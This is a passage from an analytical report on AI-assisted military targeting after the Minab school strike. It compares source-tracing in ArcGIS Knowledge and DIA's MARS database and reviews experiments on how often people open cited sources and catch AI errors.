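By that argument, the model didn't invent the target, but the software's speed may still have left people less time to check it. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalizing targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. Optional vetting by the intelligence agencies would have been the natural place to catch the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting for a campaign's opening strikes would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command requested it.

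Other critics object to the system's purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that visible damage to civilian facilities led critics to blame overreliance on AI, although the White House maintained that all the targets were legitimate military targets. The damage is good evidence that something went wrong, but it can't show whether the cause was a wrong label, a wrong coordinate or a deliberate decision to accept the damage.

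*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of an earlier period for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the United States introduced AI to its targeting there. It found no evidence that the AI reduced harm. This counts against the claim that such tools make strikes more careful by default, but it does not establish that AI caused the increase, and the tools were early ones, not today's MSS.

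An investigator deciding between the two accounts would need to know what each reviewer opened, and for how long, before approving a target. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the accuracy of the Minab target. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on the strike within 30 days of completing the report.

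## Two other designs: ArcGIS Knowledge and DIA's MARS

A reviewer who traced the Minab school's wrong label to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) would still want to know which document the label came from. ArcGIS Knowledge, a product of the American mapping company Esri, can store a value with a reference to its source document. Esri's instructions are detailed, but they describe the commercial product, not any military unit's setup. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has been building a replacement for MIDB called the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). The evidence about MARS is much more limited and consists of trade press reports of officials' remarks and one outside commentary.

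### One property, one source

ArcGIS Knowledge stores objects and links, which Esri calls entities and relationships, in a database called a knowledge graph. A provenance record ties one property of one object or link to one source. Esri's *Add provenance to a knowledge graph* explains that a property can have many records, since several sources may confirm the same fact, and that one source can support many properties. In Esri's example, a birth certificate supports a person's name, date of birth, and links to the person's parents. A driver's license can be a second source for the name.

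If the birth certificate is already in the graph as a document, a user of ArcGIS Pro, Esri's desktop application, makes it the source for the date of birth as follows.

1. Select the person, open the Properties tab and click the date of birth.
2. Click the Provenance button, which opens a form.
3. Choose a source type: a document in the graph, a web or file address, or plain text.
4. Search for the birth certificate and click it.
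5. If useful, add a comment on how the certificate supports the date.
6. Click OK and Apply, then save the edits and confirm.

The saved record has these fields.

| Field | Who fills it in | Content in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Type name | The software | Person |
| Instance ID | The software | The person's unique identifier |
| Property name | The software, from the user's selection | Date of birth |
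| Source type | The user | Document |
| Source | The user | The birth certificate |
| Source name | The software, from the document's name | The certificate's file name |
| Comment | The user, optionally | How the certificate supports the date |

An organization can add its own fields, such as a confidence level. There is no standard field for a page or passage, so someone citing a 60-page report would have to put the page number in the comment.

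A reviewer can right-click the record and open its source. If the source is a web or file address, the page or file opens. If it is a document, the software selects the document's object and lists its properties, so the reviewer may need another click to read the certificate. If it is plain text, nothing opens, but Esri suggests using the text to explain how to get the source. For Harbor Road Depot, the text could give the office that holds the interview report.

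The reviewer can also start from a source and find every record that cites it. If an agency withdraws the interview report, a colleague could list all the values that depend on it, including those on buildings nobody had thought to check. This works only for values that have records, and best when everyone cites the report the same way. If one analyst types "Interview 14" and another types "Int. report 14", the software would presumably treat them as two sources.

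### Who creates the records

Esri introduced provenance as an option in 2023, and it is still off by default. According to Esri's *Manage editing knowledge graphs*, the graph's owner or an administrator has to switch it on. They and other users with permission to edit the graph can then add records. The feature isn't available for graphs in a NoSQL database whose data the customer manages, so an agency that wants to keep its existing graph database might not be able to use it.

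Esri's instructions don't describe a setting that makes a provenance record compulsory. An analyst can type "ammunition storage" into a building's entry and save it without a source. Even when someone creates a provenance record, the source may be vague. Esri's *ProvenancePropertyInfo Class*, a page for programmers, has sample code that sets the source type to "Document" and the source to "HR records". A comment in the code says the source "can be anything, not null", so a program can't leave the field blank but could fill it with something no reviewer can open.

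A register of 2,000 buildings with five properties each would need 10,000 records. At 30 seconds per record, a user would take about 83 hours to create them by hand. Esri offers two shortcuts.

Esri's *Load data into a knowledge graph* describes a shortcut for importing a table. The user can define a rule on a page in the import tool, and the software then creates a record for each value in the selected properties. How much this helps a reviewer depends on the rule. If the user types "Register of facilities" as the source, all 10,000 records will contain those words, and the reviewer will learn no more than from a bare record of a bulk import. If the table has a column of report numbers, the user can choose that column instead, and each building's record will cite its own report. The user could also choose different columns for the name and the function, if the table lists their sources separately.

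The other shortcut, in Esri's web application, is default provenance. A user picks a source once, and the software attaches it to every property they edit afterwards. This suits an analyst who is updating several buildings from one report. But Esri's *Edit provenance in your knowledge graph* warns that the default applies to all edits in the project until someone removes it. If the analyst finishes with an interview report about an ammunition store, forgets to remove the default and then changes a clinic's function using a health ministry list, the software will record the interview as the source for the clinic's function. This is worse than recording no source, which would at least prompt a reviewer to ask where the value came from.

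Applications built on ArcGIS Knowledge might not show provenance. *arcgis.graph module*, Esri's documentation for a programming library, says that query results leave out provenance unless the developer asks for it.

### What happens when the value changes

The sample record identifies the person, the property and the source, but it has no field for the property's value, which here is a date. If someone changes the date, the record does not show which date the source supported.

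| Change | What happens to the provenance record |
|---|---|
| Someone types a new date over the old one | Esri doesn't specify, but the record probably stays |
| A program clears the date | The software deletes the record or rejects the change, depending on a setting |
| A program deletes the person | The same |
| Someone deletes the person in the web application | The software deletes the record too |
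| Someone merges the person with another | Esri doesn't specify |

Replacing one value with another is probably the most common of these changes. Esri's *Edit a knowledge graph in the investigation* explains how to type and apply a new value but doesn't mention provenance. If the provenance record stays, it will appear to support the new value. For example, if the birth certificate gives April 11, 1982, and a colleague changes the date to November 4, a reviewer would see the November date with the birth certificate as its source. Opening the certificate would expose the mismatch, but a reviewer who only checked that a source existed would be too confident in the date.

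Default provenance could make this worse. If the colleague had set a driver's license as the default, the edit would add a second record. The November date would then seem to have two sources, one of which contradicts it.

An organization could reduce this risk by adding a field that stores a copy of the value when someone creates the record. A simple program could then compare the copy with the current value and mark any record where they differ. Foundry at least keeps the source's value when someone edits a property.

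Clearing a value is safer in one respect, because the programming library rejects the change by default if the property has provenance records, and a developer has to choose to delete them. This also means that two ways of making the same correction can show the same date on the screen but leave different provenance records. An analyst who types over the old date probably keeps the birth certificate record, while a program that deletes the old date and its record before entering the new one leaves the new date without a source.

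Esri's *Edit knowledge graph data* says that deleting an object in the web application also deletes its "linked provenance" and that nobody can undo this. It isn't clear whether that phrase covers provenance records on other objects that cite the deleted object as their source. If a colleague deleted the interview report's document, the depot's function might lose its provenance record or keep one that points to a deleted document. Users would be wise to list everything that cites a document before deleting it.

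Merging raises a similar problem. Esri's *Merge entities and relationships* gives an example in which two records of one person have different birth dates, April 11 and November 4, 1982. The user chooses which object to keep, then selects one of the dates or types another. The software deletes the other object, and Esri does not say whether the deleted object's provenance records move to the one that remains. Gotham's merges at least keep the original objects' histories, so a reviewer can reconsider the merge.

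### What officials have said about MARS

MIDB holds the Pentagon's basic intelligence on foreign militaries. OODA Loop's commentary *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base* says that analysts struggle to enter large amounts of information by hand, and that the replacement, MARS, has to serve the hundreds of applications that depend on MIDB, some of them old. The developers therefore planned to run the core of MARS alongside MIDB during the transition.

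Officials have described the aims of MARS in broad terms. Jack Gumtow, then DIA's chief information officer, said it would help identify static and mobile military forces, according to ExecutiveGov. Terry Busch, the program manager, said it would store data in the cloud and serve particular analysts and missions. On its website, DIA promised a system that "pairs humans with machines to automate routine processes" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2023).

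These descriptions do not define an object in MARS. DIA was promoting object-based production in 2015, so MARS may well have an object for each base and each unit, but this is a guess from the agency's earlier plans. Even if it is right, a depot's function could be a separate value with its own source or one line in a longer entry.

The closest statement about tracing entries comes from OODA Loop, which says that each source of intelligence "must be documented as authoritative sources". This sounds like a requirement to approve whole sources before MARS uses them. Under such a rule, DIA could approve a register of facilities without recording the evidence for any one building. The commentary also says that developers must test each link, but in context this seems to mean the connections between MARS and other systems, not links from an entry to its evidence. All of this evidence comes from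 DIA or an outside commentator, not from an auditor who had checked whether entries lead to their sources.

Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then DIA's director, said that MARS "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds newer tools, according to ExecutiveGov. If so, reviewers could find MIDB's old mistakes in MARS too. A school that MIDB lists as a military building would start out with the same label in MARS, unless somebody checked it during the move. New software also can't supply a source that nobody recorded. Some entries should at least have the serial numbers of their source documents, because the Joint Staff requires them for targets.

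MARS has fallen behind schedule. In November 2023, Berrier expected it to reach initial operational capability in spring 2024 and full capability in 2025. By October 2024, officials expected full capability about a year later than planned, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). They also expected approval within weeks to run MARS on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. Katherine Bukolt, who leads the program office, said in Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* that MARS was on track for full capability in early 2026 and that DIA would then retire MIDB.

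Bukolt's statement is a forecast, so it does not establish that MARS met the date or that DIA has retired MIDB. Press accounts of the Minab strike describe MIDB as the military's authoritative register, which suggests it was still in use on February 28, 2026. However, reporters may have used the familiar name for a system that was partway through being replaced. On this evidence, the status of MARS in October 2026 is uncertain.

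### Comparing the two

| Question | ArcGIS Knowledge | MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Does each value have its own source? | It can, if the feature is on and someone creates a record | Not covered by the officials' statements |
| Does the software record the source automatically? | Only after a user sets a default or an import rule | DIA promised to automate routine work, without naming this as part of it |
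| Does the link survive an edit? | Probably, if someone types over the old value, even if the source contradicts the new one | Not covered by the officials' statements |

MARS may have the features left blank for it. DIA has good reason to keep the details of a classified database private, and officials talking to reporters about schedules would have little reason to explain how it stores a source. But descriptions of MARS as "authoritative" or "automated" are not evidence that a reviewer can click from a building's function to the report behind it.

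Recording sources automatically in MARS should be easier for new material than for old. Software that reads a report and updates a building's record already has the report's identifier, so saving it with the new value would take little extra work. An entry that someone typed into MIDB 15 years ago may have no identifier to save. Older entries often concern fixed sites, whose function can change without anyone updating the register.

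Neither design would have automatically brought up the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school. In ArcGIS Knowledge, someone would have had to add the note to the graph and link it to the building. Esri's records are for sources that support a value, so a source that contradicts one would need an explanation in the comment field or a separate link. Copying everything from MIDB into MARS would have missed the note, because it was in a separate tool.

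## Experiments on whether people open the sources they are given

Even if every value on Harbor Road Depot had a working link to its source, reviewers would still have to click it. No public experiment seems to have measured how often trained target reviewers click such links. The closest evidence comes from web users, students, researchers, ten intelligence analysts and 236 West Point cadets.

### How often people click

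The lowest rate of opening sources comes from people who were not told to check anything. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. About 12,600 of their Google searches produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked a source inside it in 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result in 8 percent. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 percent.

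The true rate for opening sources may be slightly higher than 1 percent, because Pew Research Center collected the summaries by running the searches again in April, when some summaries may have changed, and recorded only the first three sources in each. The summaries are also not the only cause of the gap between 8 and 15 percent, because Google produced them more often for long searches and for questions. Someone looking up a simple fact, such as a film's running time, also has little reason to check the answer.

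Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI chat systems, without mentioning the references. The students rarely opened sources, even though the task gave them a reason to check. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, where they clicked about 12 percent of the time and hovered over a reference about 22 percent of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. With only 12 participants, the exact percentages mean little.

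Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, which was also larger, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 American adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight AI responses, half of them wrong. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The table shows the share of questions participants answered correctly.

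| What the AI's response contained | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The scores are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. When the AI's answer was wrong and came without an explanation, adding sources raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Adding an explanation as well removed most of that gain.

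Of the 308 participants, 189 clicked no sources, and 45 clicked sources in all four tasks that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. They still answered wrongly 63 percent of the time in these cases, though the sources were real and mostly accurate. A log showing that a reviewer opened the interview report would therefore be weak evidence that they noticed the date of the visit.

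### Weighing a click against its cost

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check, often without noticing, by comparing the effort with what they expect to gain. This differs from explaining low click rates by laziness or too much trust in computers. Applied to drill-down, their account implies that a reviewer opens a source when the chance that it will change the decision, multiplied by the value of getting the decision right, outweighs the time and effort of opening it.

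Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations stop people from following wrong AI advice. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, the explanation reduced this overreliance, because it made checking the advice much less work than solving the maze alone. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further, and so did paying people more for correct answers. Advice about a maze is unusually easy to check, since everything needed is on the screen, but the experiments do show that people check more when checking takes less effort or correct answers earn them more.

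Suppose a reviewer has 45 seconds for the depot's target, which has six linked items that each take 30 seconds to read. Reading all six would take three minutes, but the reviewer has time to read only one in full, with 15 seconds left to decide. If only the interview report reveals a problem, and nothing on the screen suggests which item to open, the reviewer has a one-in-six chance of opening it.

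The expected gain from each click is small. Suppose one target in 20 has a serious error, and one of that target's six items reveals the error.

- A reviewer who opens one item at random for each target finds an error once in 120 clicks. At 30 seconds each, that is an hour of reading per error found.
- If the screen points to the right item, the reviewer finds an error once in 20 clicks, or every ten minutes of reading.
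- If only one target in 200 has an error and the reviewer again chooses at random, finding one takes ten hours of reading.

An hour of reading is easily justified if it prevents the bombing of a clinic. But the reviewer experiences 119 clicks that change nothing, while a queue of targets waits. The reviewer does the work of checking and the organization gets most of the benefit, so it would be unwise to let the reviewer alone decide whether to open the sources.

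The third case also suggests why better software can make people check less. A review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues quote in the cadet study described below, found that people followed wrong advice more often when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. When errors are rare, skipping the check is nearly always harmless, so people learn to skip it.

A builder can change the calculation by making the check quicker. If the screen showed the type and date of each item, the reviewer might scan all six in 15 seconds, notice that the visit to the depot was two years ago, and spend the other 30 seconds on the interview report. That would leave none of the 45 seconds for reflection, but the reviewer would at least have read the right report. A link to a long document saves much less time. According to *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), search engines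 that use language models commonly link to the full text of a document, so the user still has to find the relevant passage.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people engaged with sources substantially more when the evidence was shown beside the AI's output than when they were given the usual links. Participants treated the evidence as the most important consideration whether or not they also had an explanation. For the depot, the equivalent would be to show the sentence about shells, with its date, beside "ammunition storage". Someone would still have to choose the sentence, and a badly chosen one could mislead a reviewer who no longer saw a need to open the report.

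The other option is to spend more time on every target. At 45 seconds each, one person can review 80 targets in an hour. Reading all six items for each target would take that person four hours, or one hour with four people. An organization that can't spare three more people could reserve full reading for fixed sites like the depot.

### Whether an explanation helps people catch errors

Fok (2023) argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A clear account of the AI's reasoning is not enough, because wrong reasoning can be clear too. Fok adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation, which limits how much explanations can help. Builders may be tempted to offer explanations instead of sources because they often take less effort to read.

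Kim and colleagues' results fit this argument. Their participants could not tell from a fluent paragraph alone whether its facts were true, and the paragraph made them agree with the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that when people found a model's reasoning or a summary of it helpful, they tended to believe the answer was correct and became worse at spotting wrong answers. Asking reviewers whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to test it.

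Other results seem to count against Fok. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and the AI's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
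| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped in both situations, without any outside source. This is good evidence against the view that explanations always increase overreliance. It is weaker evidence against Fok, because an LSAT question usually contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can verify each step of the explanation against the question. Even then, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

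People's overall accuracy fell slightly when they saw the probabilities, from 48.5 to 47.0 percent. They recovered from wrong answers more often, by 7.5 points, but their agreement with right answers fell by the same amount. They seem to have become more doubtful of all the answers, whether right or wrong.

Readers can also sometimes find an error without opening a source, if the explanation is detailed enough to contradict itself. Three of the wrong explanations used by Kim and colleagues contained contradictions. For example, one put Brazil's share of South America's population at over two thirds, then gave figures that came to about half. People were right 30.3 percent of the time after these explanations and 16.7 percent after the consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference might partly reflect the questions.

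To check the explanation for a target, a reviewer needs the evidence in front of them. They can easily compare "Launch tubes visible at the left end of the vehicle" with an image on the same screen. "The building stores ammunition because a visitor saw shells" could be just as persuasive, but they can't check it without the interview report. A longer explanation would not help unless it included something from the report, such as the date.

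### Analysts, researchers and cadets

The study closest to intelligence work is *SmartBook* (2023), which describes a tool that writes situation reports from news articles and links each claim to its source. Ten intelligence analysts explored the reports and then gave interviews. They examined the sources closely at first but checked them less as they got used to the tool. By the end, three felt they could trust it without further research, and three others thought further research was necessary. Two said their trust depended on how much harm a mistake could do.

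Two decision-makers from Canadian government boards also took part. They mostly read the summaries, and thought source transparency was important, but less important than getting information quickly and in the right format. Two people are too few to generalize from, but someone who approves targets has more in common with them than with an analyst who writes reports. The sessions had no comparison group and no planted errors, so they don't show whether the analysts stopped checking too early. Checking less would have been sensible if the tool was reliable.

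*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two texts written by a language model, one with ordinary source citations and one with a more detailed display. The detailed display broke the model's answers into separate claims, matched them to evidence in the source papers, and marked those without support. It also listed what the answer had left out, which reviewers of the depot would need to see.

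The researchers trusted the model less after using the detailed display, with an average score of 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. But they edited its text no more than they did with ordinary citations, with an average of 0.75 compared with 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no edits. They clicked on the evidence somewhat more often, but the difference could be due to chance. They also found the detailed display harder to use.

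Over half the participants blamed the time limit, which was about 20 minutes per task. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The software was also slow, and some people may have checked a passage and found nothing to change. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 other participants, some of whom had rushed through without using the tool's features. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of a display, but a study of target reviewers should include people who rush, because the military would most need to know about them.

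Military training may help people resist bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the 236 cadets with 702 members of the public who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

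In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did, so military training may not explain the whole gap.

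The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the recommendation came from a system or analyst described as extensively tested. If the description is true, this is a modest exception to Fok's rule, because the description doesn't help anyone check the identification of a particular aircraft. The result also gives some support to linking detections to the model's test results.

However, the cadets had no sources to open. In the easier rounds, the picture was the evidence, and the cadets committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a target reviewer usually starts with someone else's conclusion. Kahn and colleagues also could not test whether people miss a problem because the software gives no warning. Officials described that mistake after the Minab strike, saying staff had expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

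### From these experiments to target reviewers

The click rates are a poor guide to how often target reviewers open sources, so Pew's figures are not evidence that a reviewer opens one source in a hundred. Target reviewers have far more at stake than someone searching Google, and the maze experiments and the analysts' comments both suggest that people check more when the stakes are higher. Reviewers also have a professional duty to check and may have to defend their decisions later.

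People may also open sources more often when they are being watched. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and the click rate was 63.8 percent, compared with 25.8 percent in the online experiment. The tasks differed in other ways, but people probably check more when they have to describe what they are doing. A supervised military trial could therefore overestimate how much checking happens on an ordinary night shift.

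The effects of time pressure and habit should carry over better, because nothing about a targeting cell would obviously remove either one. The NASA researchers relied on the model when time was short, even though they were experts, and the analysts checked less as they got used to the tool. The cadets' results suggest that training might reduce the effect, but even a trained reviewer can't do three minutes of reading in 45 seconds. How often reviewers face such limits is unknown, because Maven's published strike rates don't show the time spent on each target.

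The missing experiment would have trained target reviewers check realistic targets with planted errors. *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies* (2022) used a similar setting, a 30-minute exercise in which analysts took over another analyst's investigation. It compared displays of what the earlier analyst had covered and done, and examined the new analysts' confidence and strategies, but the new analysts did not have to approve or reject a target.

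A better test could randomly assign each reviewer one of three screens: a target with no links, one with ordinary links, or one with the key extract and its date beside each claim. Some reviewers would have 45 seconds per target and others five minutes. If 60 reviewers each examined 100 old or invented targets, five of them with errors, the test would provide 300 chances to catch an error. The researchers would need to record which sources people opened, which errors they caught and how many sound targets they rejected, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Spreading the work over several weeks would show whether reviewers check less as they get used to the task.

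Some planted errors should be ones that the linked sources don't reveal, like the analyst's note about the Minab school. Reviewers who open all six items and find them consistent may approve a target with such an error more confidently than reviewers who open none.
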